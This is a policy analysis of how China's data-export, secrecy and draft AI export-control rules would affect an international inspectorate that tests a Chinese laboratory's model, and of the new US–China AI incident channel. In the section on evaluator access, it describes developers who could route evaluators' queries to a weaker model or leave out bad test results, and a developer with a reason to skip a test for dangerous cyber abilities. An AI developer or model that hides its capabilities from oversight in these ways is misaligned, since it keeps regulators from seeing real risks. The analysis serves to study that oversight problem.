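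Two more changes took effect on 1 January 2026. The CAC's certification measures gave companies an alternative to the standard contract. According to Mondaq's *Checking In, Checking Out*, a three-year certificate covers repeated transfers to foreign affiliates, which suits a multinational company better than a developer reporting to an international body. The amended Cybersecurity Law ties penalties more closely to the harm done and allows lighter treatment for companies that cooperate and correct their mistakes. It also lets the authorities sanction foreign organisations that endanger China's cybersecurity, including by freezing their assets.

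Enforcement has also become more visible. In July 2026, China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) reported a 10 million yuan fine on the travel company Ctrip for illegally exporting personal data. After a data breach at Dior's Shanghai business in May 2025, the police found that the company had sent customers' data to Paris without a valid export route, proper notice, separate consent or encryption. The penalty became public that September. Mondaq's *China Cross-border Data Transfer* (2026) concludes that regulators look beyond the breach itself, so an AI developer that reports an incident may reasonably expect the authorities to examine its earlier exports as well.

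### The current thresholds

The rules now depend on the kind of data, how many people the data describe, and whether the exporter operates critical information infrastructure, meaning networks the country relies on.

| What the company exports | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Important data, in any amount | Security assessment |
| Any personal information, if the company operates critical information infrastructure | Security assessment |
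| Ordinary personal information of 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information of 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal information of 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information of fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal information of fewer than 100,000 people | None of these |
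| Data that are neither personal nor important | None of these |

The Personal Information Protection Law treats information as sensitive if its misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. Sensitive information includes health details, financial accounts, religious beliefs, movements and anything about a child under 14. Companies add up their exports from 1 January each year, counting people rather than files. The Beijing list removes duplicates, so a user with 40 logged conversations counts once.

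Some transfers of personal information need none of the three routes, even when they exceed the limits. These include transfers for a hotel booking the customer asked for, of necessary staff records, or in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or property. Companies making exempt transfers must still tell people about them, obtain consent where the law requires it, and assess the effect on privacy. Rules in force since September 2026 also ease the burden on companies that hold data on fewer than 100,000 people, but a leading AI developer would rarely hold data on so few.

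### What an assessment involves

The company first assesses the purpose, necessity and risks of the transfer and agrees on a legal document with the foreign recipient. It then applies through the provincial CAC office, which has five working days to check that the file is complete. The national CAC has seven working days to decide whether to accept the application and another 45 to assess it, or longer if the case is complicated. Without an extension, the official stages take up to 57 working days, more than 11 weeks. A company that disagrees with the result has 15 working days to ask the CAC for a second review, which is final.

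That would fit within the 120 days that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows for the first chip register, but only if companies applied almost immediately. The later updates, due every 90 days, would be easier because an approval lasts three years and covers repeated transfers of the kind described in the application.

Approvals are narrow, however. According to the law firm Hunton, the conditions the CAC set out in July 2026 for a three-year extension include an unchanged purpose, scope, exporter and recipient, and growth of no more than 20% in the volume of important data. If the authorities treated chip records as important data, a fast-growing operator might have to submit a new application.

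The document agreed with the recipient may cause more trouble than the timetable. It must restrict the recipient from passing the data on, which conflicts with the draft treaty's rule that the inspectorate forward everything to Washington and Beijing. The CAC also considers the data laws of the recipient's country, so its reviewers would have to decide whether that meant the inspectorate's host country, the United States, or both.

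In the published results, most applications to export important data passed. By March 2025, the CAC had completed 298 assessments, 44 of which involved important data. Seven of those 44 (15.9%) failed. The 44 applications covered 509 items of important data, and the CAC allowed 325 of them (63.9%) to leave China. A company could therefore pass the assessment and still have to remove some of the data it had applied to export.

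Chik reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the CAC had approved more than 90% of data exports in 2024. Most failures occurred because companies lacked the required consent from individuals, and a few because companies had not shown that exporting important data was necessary.

These rates only count applications that reached a decision. Early figures from Beijing, in a law-firm note that Wang co-wrote, include those that did not. By 9 January 2024, 117 organisations had submitted applications, and the CAC had accepted 45 for assessment and approved 39. That is 87% of accepted applications but only a third of those submitted, although some of the rest were probably still in progress. The figures also come mostly from businesses sending data to business partners, so they do not indicate how the CAC would treat a foreign body asking for an AI company's cyber results.

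### The laboratory's report and its logs

The example laboratory's model report contains no personal information. If the laboratory does not operate critical information infrastructure, has exported nothing else this year, and has received no notice that any of its data are important, it could send the report's figures on size, computation and test scores without an assessment. Sending the weights would also raise export control questions, which Article 25 of the Data Security Law leaves to other legislation.

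The full incident logs on 30,000 users need a security assessment because they include health details on 12,000 people, which puts the laboratory over the limit for sensitive information. If the logs contained only ordinary personal information, the laboratory would be well below the 100,000 limit and would need neither an assessment nor a standard contract.

| Version of the logs | People with ordinary information only | People with sensitive information | Route |
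|---|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | 18,000 | 12,000 | Security assessment |
| Complete logs, with names replaced by codes | 18,000 | 12,000 | Security assessment |
| Logs with 2,001 of the health users left out | 18,000 | 9,999 | Standard contract or certification |
| Logs with all health details deleted | 30,000 | 0 | None of the three |
| Statistics that cannot identify anyone | 0 | 0 | None of the three |

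Replacing names with codes only de-identifies information. The law still treats it as personal, because someone could identify people by combining it with other records, such as the laboratory's list of codes. Information stops being personal once it is anonymised, meaning that it can no longer identify anyone and the process cannot be reversed. Conversations with a chatbot are difficult to anonymise because people mention their employers, towns and relatives in passing. A table showing how many users received dangerous instructions, and on which dates, would be much easier to produce.

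Deleting the health details works only if the laboratory finds everything sensitive. Some of the 30,000 users have probably typed bank details or are under 14, so the count of 12,000 is probably too low. If it is, the fourth version in the table would need at least a standard contract.

The laboratory can lawfully leave out 2,001 people if investigators don't need their logs, but it can't send the data in two batches to stay under the limit, because the rules forbid splitting a transfer to avoid an assessment. The limit applies to the yearly total. If the laboratory sends 6,000 people's health details abroad under a standard contract in March, and another 5,000 people's in October after a second incident, the total of 11,000 is over the limit. MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026) reports that the CAC requires a company in this situation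 to apply for an assessment that also covers the data it has already sent.

The standard contract is governed by Chinese law and requires the foreign recipient to accept supervision by the Chinese regulator. An international inspectorate would be reluctant to sign it, because international organisations normally have legal immunity in the countries where they work.

The laboratory might also need users' consent to send their logs abroad, and one of those users may have caused the incident. The emergency exemption removes the need for an assessment while lives or property are at risk, but it is harder to apply to an investigation of an attack that ended weeks ago.

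Whether reading the logs counts as a cross-border transfer also depends on where the inspectors are. In October 2025, the CAC explained that foreign staff who view data while in China, without sending them out, do not make a cross-border transfer. Remote access from another country does count as one. An inspector could therefore read all 30,000 logs at the laboratory without a security assessment, although the privacy rules on sharing personal information would still apply. Reading a power meter in the hall would not export data either, but having the meter transmit its readings to an office abroad would. Reading important data on site would also avoid an assessment, but not the rule on foreign law enforcement.

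### The bar on foreign courts and law enforcement

Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law, China's competent authorities handle requests for data from foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies according to Chinese law and treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. The article also bars organisations and individuals in China from giving such bodies any data stored in the country without those authorities' approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same restriction to personal information.

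Unlike the export thresholds, Article 36 applies to any amount of data, whatever its sensitivity. If a foreign prosecutor asked a laboratory for a single published test score stored on a server in Hangzhou, the laboratory would technically need approval to provide it. The article does not name the authority that grants approval, set a deadline for its decision, or list grounds for refusal.

The law firm Han Kun (2021) notes that penalties first appeared in the second draft of the Data Security Law, and that legislators raised the maximum significantly in the final text. Fines are higher for illegally exporting important data than for disclosing data to foreign authorities without approval, and the Personal Information Protection Law allows larger fines than either.

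| Violation | Ordinary fine on the company | Fine in serious cases | Maximum fine on a responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving data to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without approval (Data Security Law) | 100,000 to 1 million yuan | 1 million to 5 million yuan | 500,000 yuan |
| Illegally exporting important data | 100,000 to 1 million yuan | 1 million to 10 million yuan | 1 million yuan |
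| Breaking the core data rules and endangering national interests | 2 million to 10 million yuan | The same range | None specified |
| Breaking the Personal Information Protection Law, including Article 41 | Up to 1 million yuan | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover | 1 million yuan |

The authorities can also suspend a company's business or revoke its licence for any of these violations. For a developer with billions in revenue, that is a greater threat than a fine of 5 million yuan.

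Cory contrasts Article 36 with the Chinese state's access to data, which he considers almost unlimited and free from independent review. The contrast is fair, but other countries have similar restrictions. Since 1968, France has prohibited supplying commercial information for foreign legal proceedings outside treaty channels, and American law generally prevents technology companies from giving the contents of users' messages directly to foreign governments.

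### Would an inspectorate count?

Neither law defines a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body, so the answer would depend on how governments designed the inspectorate.

The bar could well apply to a team of American officials. The Chinese word for law enforcement, *zhifa*, commonly covers regulators that issue fines and revoke licences as well as the police. The US Commerce Department is such a regulator, and it enforces American export controls on chips. If one of its inspectors found that the laboratory had obtained restricted chips, the department could use the finding against the laboratory or its suppliers. A Chinese lawyer would therefore have good reason to tell the laboratory to obtain approval before answering an inspector's question.

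The case for applying Article 36 is weaker for an international organisation with China on its governing council. The article's official English translation uses both "foreign" and "overseas", but the Chinese text uses *waiguo*, meaning a foreign country, for both. An organisation that China has joined is not a foreign country's agency. It would also check whether states had kept their promises, and would have no power to prosecute or fine companies. It would be more like a weapons inspectorate, which reports its findings to member governments, than a police force.

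The draft treaty's forwarding rule blurs this distinction, because a laboratory that gave its logs to the inspectorate would in effect be giving them to Washington, and perhaps to the agency that enforces chip controls. Chinese officials who wanted to apply Article 36 could argue that the inspectorate was only passing the data on. Barring American enforcement agencies from receiving or using inspection data would weaken that argument considerably.

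Filing written reports through the national authority avoids most of the difficulty, but the ministry would need its own legal basis for passing them on. Article 38 of the Data Security Law requires state bodies to keep confidential the trade secrets and personal information they obtain in their duties, and forbids them to provide such data to others illegally. In inspections and interviews, however, the laboratory's staff would deal with foreigners directly, so they would need advance approval, either for the whole inspection or through an exception in the agreement itself.

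The current text is unclear enough that a careful laboratory would ask for permission before cooperating, even with an international body. Without a named authority or a deadline, its request could go unanswered until the inspection was over.

### Chinese documents in American courts

American judges regularly have to decide whether Chinese law prevents a company from disclosing information. In a US lawsuit, both sides must hand over relevant documents before trial, a stage called discovery, and Chinese companies sometimes reply that their own law forbids it. Since the Supreme Court's 1987 decision in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale*, a case about a French company, such a ban has not automatically excused a company from discovery. Judges weigh the importance of the documents, how specific the request is, where the information came from, whether the other side could get it another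 way, and the interests of the two countries.

An American court can also seek evidence under the Hague Evidence Convention by sending a request to China's Ministry of Justice, which reviews it and passes it to a Chinese court. For pre-trial discovery, China has limited its obligations to documents that are clearly listed in the request and directly and closely connected with the case. An inspectorate looking for unexpected problems would learn little under such a condition.

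In *In re Valsartan, Losartan, and Irbesartan Products Liability Litigation*, patients sued over contaminated blood-pressure drugs. Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical, a Chinese manufacturer, withheld internal documents, arguing that Chinese secrecy law barred their release. In December 2021, Thomas Vanaskie, a retired federal appeals judge appointed by the court to handle such disputes, ordered the company to produce documents it had withheld. This was nearly three years after the courts combined the patients' lawsuits, though the secrecy dispute took up only part of that time.

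In *Philips Medical Systems v. Buan*, a dispute over trade secrets for X-ray tubes, Chinese companies accused of using the secrets cited the Data Security Law among their reasons for not producing documents. In March 2022, almost three years after Philips sued, a federal court in Chicago ordered them to produce documents.

*Cadence Design Systems v. Syntronic* concerned 24 computers in China that Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, suspected of holding unlicensed copies of its products. Syntronic's Chinese affiliate refused to send them to the United States for inspection, arguing that the Personal Information Protection Law required the consent of the employees who had used them. In June 2022, about a year after the lawsuit began, Joseph Spero, a magistrate judge in California, ordered the company to send the computers. The Chinese law waives consent when a company must process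 information to fulfil a statutory duty, and Spero concluded that a duty under American law qualified.

The CAC might well disagree with that interpretation. A company that followed Spero's order could satisfy the American court and still face a penalty in China. A laboratory's staff could face the same risk if an inspectorate decided for itself that Chinese law allowed a disclosure. A ruling from the Chinese authority that enforces the law would protect them much better.

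All three decisions favoured disclosure, but they are a poor guide to how often Chinese law blocks it, since many disputes end in a settlement or compromise before any judge rules. American courts can also fine a company that disobeys, let a jury assume that the missing documents were damaging, or decide the case against it, so companies with customers or assets in the United States have a reason to comply even when they fear punishment at home. An inspectorate would have no such power over a Chinese developer, and could only report a refusal to disclose to the governments that signed the agreement.

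## Letting outsiders examine a model

A foreign government that doubted the example laboratory's model report would want to examine the model. An agreement could allow this to different degrees, from asking the model questions over the internet to receiving a copy of its weights. In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls that would let foreigners keep using China's most advanced models online but require developers to get a licence before sending the weights abroad.

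### What each level of access reveals

A written report gives evaluators only the developer's account of its model. They can check whether the figures are consistent, and would be suspicious of a claim that the laboratory's 78-day training run took only two weeks. But they cannot tell whether the developer left out a bad result or never ran the test.

With query access, evaluators send questions to the model over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program use another. They can measure how well the model writes code or helps with a cyberattack, and how easily users can bypass its safeguards. They cannot see which model is answering, so the developer could send their questions to a weaker or more cautious one. If the model refuses a request, they may not know whether it could have complied. The developer also sees every question,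 which would worry a government whose tests draw on secret knowledge of weapons.

Tests on the developer's premises remove some of these doubts. Evaluators could watch staff load the weights and compute a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if any of the weights change. If the file on the public servers has the same fingerprint, the evaluators are testing the real product. The developer could also switch off the safeguards, or let evaluators briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities that normally stay hidden. Holding the laboratory's 4.8 terabytes of weights would take at least 60 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Evaluators would still have to trust that the developer had not hidden another model.

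If the developer handed over the weights, evaluators could run all these tests on their own machines without the developer watching, and add better tests as they appeared. They could also study the model's internal calculations. To learn what data the developer had used and verify how much computation the training took, they would need the source code and training records as well. The recipient could also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer could never be sure of getting every copy back.

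### The proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The catalogue already covers some AI. In 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, the ministries added technology for personalised recommendations and for AI interfaces. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* reports that both entries remain in the current version, which took effect on 15 July 2025.

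A draft revision of China's technology export catalogue would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. According to *技术出口目录修订* (2026), a note from the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, six of the AI technologies would be banned from export and 17 restricted.

The proposed bans cover large models trained on core data and offered as a service. They also cover technology for generating and disguising malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The bans extend to high-performance AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks themselves) intended mainly for use in those systems, and to highly accurate systems that help protect China's cross-border data by detecting AI-generated media.

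The restricted list is broader. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it covers software that finds security flaws, several agent technologies, AI chip design, and methods for linking and scheduling clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. It also covers voiceprint recognition and translation of Chinese and ethnic minority languages. Most of these entries have performance thresholds.

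For an AI agreement, the most important entry concerns the core technology of large models: the weights, key checkpoints, underlying source code, architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient. The entry applies to a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten in certain public evaluations when the developer exports it.

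ChinaTalk (2026) notes that the computation threshold matches the one in a 2023 US executive order and a Californian law, SB 53. As of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it. The largest were trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk. The parameter threshold affects more companies, because many Chinese developers save computation by building very large models that use only a small part of their network for each task. Four Chinese models had already passed 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Developers could try to avoid the parameter threshold by building slightly smaller models.

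The ranking condition is the vaguest. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms in China and abroad, but does not specify whose ranking counts. The rankings can concern overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, so a model could need a licence because it scored well on safety. An unchanged model could also stop meeting the condition if rivals overtook it before the developer exported it.

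### Training data as a separate test

A model trained on important data would also be restricted, whatever its size. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exclusions. One applies if important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data, the developer has taken the necessary security measures, the model does not reproduce that data in its answers, and that data has not substantially improved research into the field's core technologies. The other applies if the important data are lawfully available to the public.

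*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes the proposed restriction as covering models that were both trained on important data and had 2 trillion parameters, or that ranked in the top ten. The law firms instead treat the data and size conditions as separate, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal add that a model outside the important-data entry could still fall under the others. The law firms' reading is more likely to be right because they work through the individual entries.

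Unlike the data export rules, the data test applies even if the training data never leave China. If the laboratory trained a model on 20 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and measured the share by tokens, it could use up to 20 billion tokens of important data without exceeding the 0.1% limit. It would have to know which data were important. The data export rules let a company wait for official notice of this, but the commerce ministry has not offered model exporters the same protection. The draft would also ban the export of models trained on core data.

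### Registration now, licences later

The bans and licences are only proposals, but the announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must now register on a commerce ministry platform before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including exports already under way. They must register when they transfer ownership abroad, license technology in China for use abroad, or let the technology's owner or controller become a foreign entity. The ministry can add other situations by notice. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration while a draft was still open for comment.

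Exporters decide for themselves whether China's draft export controls cover their technology. 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) reports that they must identify the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value of the export. The form also requires the technology's secrecy grade and the circumstances of any export made without a contract. ChinaTalk suggests this last requirement may be aimed at open-source releases and code shared within a corporate group.

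Registration is a filing, not an approval (National Law Review, 2026). A developer that registered could therefore send its weights to an inspectorate now, unless the current catalogue or another law prevented it. But the commerce ministry would know about the transfer in advance and could try to stop it, because the Foreign Trade Law lets the ministry temporarily ban or restrict a technology outside the catalogue if the State Council approves.

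Under China's technology export rules, a company with a restricted technology needs a letter of intent from the authorities before it begins substantive negotiations or signs a contract, and then an export licence. If these rules applied to model testing, a laboratory would need official permission even to negotiate the terms on which an inspectorate would receive its model's weights.

The ministries accepted comments until 15 November and do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes a proposal, although the law firm may have written the text earlier. Akin wrote on 20 November that the list of technologies and the activities requiring registration were unsettled.

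### Online use, copies abroad and open-source releases

The answers to journalists that the commerce ministry published with the announcement focus on whether a restricted technology moves from China to another country. Using a restricted model through an API, app, website or online software service would not count as exporting it. The customer receives the model's outputs, but not its weights or the ability to run it independently.

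This exclusion would allow foreign evaluators to query the model, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that any controlled technical documents or model files the company also supplies need a separate check. The rules on personal information and important data would apply too. A foreign government could buy an ordinary subscription without asking the laboratory for special access, but it could test only the public version, with the safeguards on.

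The ministry also excludes "lightweight" versions that run on a customer's device, but does not define the term. Evaluators could use such a version to study what the public was using on phones. They would learn less about the full model, because shrinking a model can change its abilities.

Running a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export even if the developer kept control of it. However, the developer could get an automatic licence for its own overseas cloud, where the ministry considers the risks relatively controllable. The developer might therefore put its model in a data centre it ran in Singapore and let evaluators test it there. The licence would not necessarily allow it to give the evaluators a copy.

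The proposed controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so foreign governments can download and test those models without China's cooperation. They learn less this way than from a full inspection, because the developers usually keep their training data and training code private.

National Law Review points out that a first release would not qualify as already public. The ministry proposes automatic licensing for open-source releases of restricted technology, and promises in its answers that companies could in effect export as soon as they filed. The procedures and eligibility criteria are still undecided. ChinaTalk notes that developers have an incentive to publish large models before the final rules are issued.

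Together, the proposals could make it easier for a laboratory to publish its weights than to send them confidentially to an inspectorate. Publication would qualify for an automatic licence, but the ministry has offered no such licence for a transfer to a foreign evaluator.

Tests at the laboratory would probably need no licence if the evaluators took away only results, since no technology would leave China. Notes on the model's architecture or copies of its training code would be harder to get approved, because the draft covers both. China's separate Export Control Law covers supplying a controlled item to a foreign person or organisation, even within China, as well as moving it out of the country, much like the American "deemed export" rule. That law governs military and dual-use goods and technologies, while Announcement No. 48 concerns a different list. If Beijing later added model weights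 to the dual-use list, giving them to a foreign evaluator in Hangzhou could count as an export.

### Trade secrets and the July talks

The draft followed several other measures to keep AI technology in China. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the Regulations on Trade Secret Protection, which cover data and algorithms and took effect on 1 June 2026. The Straits Times' *China adds data and AI to trade secret rules to block leaks*, another Bloomberg report, says that companies must limit employees' access to files by rank, hide sensitive details and track what users do. The regulations also set security requirements for remote work and cross-border collaboration. They target infringement outside China but do not specify how officials would enforce this.

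A company can normally choose to show its trade secrets to others, so the regulations should not stop the laboratory from admitting evaluators. The laboratory would, however, have to control and record which files each evaluator opened. That would suit an agreement that allowed supervised reading, but the laboratory would also learn exactly what interested the evaluators. An engineer who showed them source code without the company's permission could be in serious trouble. The authorities have also begun restricting foreign travel by leading AI researchers, so the laboratory's staff might be unable to help with tests abroad.

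In July 2026, regulators were discussing export controls on frontier models with China's main AI companies, according to reports cited by Mondaq. The tiered controls would have covered both the weights and the transfer of core training data abroad. The October draft controls the weights but not online use, so it does not cut foreigners off from the most advanced models.

### Testing the example laboratory's model

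The laboratory's model has 2.4 trillion parameters and took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, so it meets two of the three conditions for restriction, and its position in world rankings does not matter. Making the model smaller would not lift the controls, because the computation used to train it would still exceed the limit. The table covers only the export catalogue. The laboratory would also need to comply with the secrecy and data laws, including the ban on giving data to foreign law-enforcement bodies without approval.

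| Access | Before a new catalogue takes effect | If the ministries adopt the draft | What evaluators could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report giving size, computation and scores | Free | Free, unless it explains the architecture or training methods in usable detail | Whether the laboratory's figures are consistent |
| Queries over the internet | Free | Free | How the version they are given behaves |
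| Tests on the premises, taking away only results | Probably free | Probably free | What the model can do without safeguards, and whether it matches the public version |
| Reading source code on the premises | Unclear | Probably licensed if notes or copies leave China | How the laboratory built and trained the model |
| Weights or source code sent to the inspectorate | Registration | Licensed | Almost everything about how the model works, but not necessarily what data it learned from |
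| Weights published for everyone | Possibly registration | Automatic licence | The same as a transfer of weights, without the source code |
| Weights of a version trained on core data | Registration | Blocked | Nothing from the weights |

The last row could matter even if the laboratory used no core data itself. The government agency in the leased hall could train the laboratory's model further on core data. If the agency then used its version to provide a service, the draft would ban that version's export, while the laboratory could still apply for a licence to export its own. An inspectorate that received the laboratory's weights would learn little from them about how the agency had changed the model.

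The laboratory's cyber tests could also change the model's legal status. The draft would restrict AI technology that exceeds certain benchmarks for finding security flaws, and ban the most dangerous technology for generating malicious code. It is unclear whether these entries would cover a general-purpose model with such abilities. If they did, a test showing that the model could write malware that rewrote itself to avoid detection might turn a licensed export into a banned one. A foreign government would then be unable to obtain the model it had most reason to examine. The ministry's exclusion for online use mentions only restricted models, so even querying a banned model might not be allowed. The laboratory would therefore have a reason to avoid running the test.

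### Safety, leverage and protecting a lead

In its answers, the ministry gives safety as the first reason for the AI controls. It says hostile groups could use some of these technologies to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and the controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The ministry also argues that other major economies have similar controls and that the proposal is not aimed at any country.

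Other observers emphasise China's commercial and political interests. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the draft targets industries in which China has "a growing edge". ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of foreign dependencies on China that Beijing can use as leverage. It divides the AI entries into those that mainly protect intellectual property and those that mainly protect state security. It adds that Xi Jinping sees the two as connected, and quotes a 2020 speech in which he said that protecting intellectual property affects national security.

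HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary from a Hong Kong news site, welcomes China's export controls as a way to protect the country's lead and gain leverage against American restrictions on chips. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that Chinese analysts consider the update necessary to protect national security and prevent the loss of core technologies.

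The draft supports both explanations. A ban on exporting tools for malicious code fits the concern about misuse. But two of the grounds for the top-ten condition, worldwide usage and training efficiency, indicate commercial success more than danger. Concern about misuse alone also makes the proposed automatic licences for open-source releases hard to explain, because a malicious group could download the published weights. Beijing probably wants to prevent some dangerous uses, keep valuable technology at home and let Chinese companies continue to win users abroad.

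Beijing's motives would affect negotiations over testing. If its main concern were misuse, it might accept evaluators who could show that they would keep the weights secure. If it wanted leverage, secure handling would not be enough, and Beijing might ask for something in return, such as relief from American chip controls or equal access to American models.

### No exemption for safety testing

The ministry's published answers contain no exemption for transfers to an international body for safety testing. The proposed automatic licences for AI cover open-source releases, Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, overseas chip manufacturing, joint research using foreign resources, and work on international standards. The Chinese wording leaves the list open, so the ministries could add safety testing without changing the basic design of the controls.

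An inspectorate might try to fit its work into one of the existing categories. A joint project to develop safety tests could count as research using foreign resources, and a common evaluation method could become an international standard. Neither category clearly covers asking for a company's weights to check whether it has broken an agreement, because the inspectorate would be examining the company rather than doing research with it.

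The ministry also promises "more convenience and support" for technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025. This would apply to exports needed for capacity-building, sharing technology and making rules together. Testing might count as part of making rules, but the ministry does not mention testing or explain what the support would involve. Even if testing were covered, an inspectorate set up under a separate agreement with the United States could not assume that it qualified.

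The biomedical part of the same draft has broader exemptions, which would allow automatic licences for restricted technologies in public health emergencies and humanitarian relief. The AI part has no equivalent for a dangerous model or a serious incident. If investigators needed a model's weights to find out why it had attacked a hospital network, the laboratory would have to apply for an ordinary licence.

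## Warning other governments of an AI incident

If a Chinese AI agent shut down an American hospital's computers, officials in Washington would want to know within hours whether it was an accident. They could not wait for the developer to get an export licence for its model. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warnings about such incidents, but neither government has published rules for using it.

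### The agreement of September 2026

Official AI talks between China and the United States had lapsed for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, dates the previous round to May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Between 20 and 23 September, trade negotiators worked out the form of the talks. In a statement carried in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the Chinese commerce ministry said that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent would run the dialogue within the existing trade consultations and had already held a first session.

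Different officials led the 2024 round. The US National Security Council and State Department headed the American side, and the CAC and the industry ministry supported the Chinese side, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Bessent and He negotiate tariffs, and neither runs an office that receives reports of cyberattacks, so a warning would have to pass between departments in one capital before it reached the other country.

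Each government published two or three sentences on AI, which ChinaTechNews prints side by side. In both texts, the governments create a dialogue on risks and benefits and agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and schedules the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text uses "AI" and "in November". The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed on Trump's term, but China's foreign ministry would only say that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Washington uses the term for AI in general, so the difference probably doesn't limit the channel to the most advanced systems. A more serious gap is that neither text obliges either government to send a warning.

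The Chinese and US armed forces separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Some AI incidents might fall under that memorandum instead. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, retells a CNN report of 18 September about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. A chatbot used by US military analysts wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air to support a boarding when a senior analyst rejected the report. The commentary treats this near miss as the reason for the channel, but its only evidence is that the dates are close, and neither government has linked the two. Reports from AI companies would not have revealed the error, because it happened inside a military command.

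### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Some news reports then claimed they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes this claim in its headline, but its text traces the phrase to an NBC interview. In it, Trump said he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, and that they "didn't get into the definition".

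The official record does not confirm an agreement on guardrails. Global Times (2026) reported the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. In its readout, China also promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for overall relations, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The White House had not released its own readout when HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared shortly after the meeting. Trump's interview shows only that he and Xi discussed limits.

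Bessent made a second claim the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

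The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not name a contact point or define what counts as an incident. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Bessent has suggested that later talks could cover protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

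### Triggers and contacts

Experts disagree about what should trigger a warning. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. A similar breach between China and the United States would trigger a warning under Triolo's criterion, but under Chan's only if it caused serious harm.

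Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government is unlikely to report an attack it ordered, so the channel would mostly carry reports of accidents and of crimes by private groups. It could also help a government show that an accident was not an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, doubts that either side can currently give that assurance if its AI agents get into the other's sensitive infrastructure.

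Someone also has to decide whether an event has crossed the threshold. Huxiu's commentary calls this the main disagreement and reports that China insists on reciprocity so that Washington cannot define the terms alone. It adds that Beijing has not said which office would answer calls on the line.

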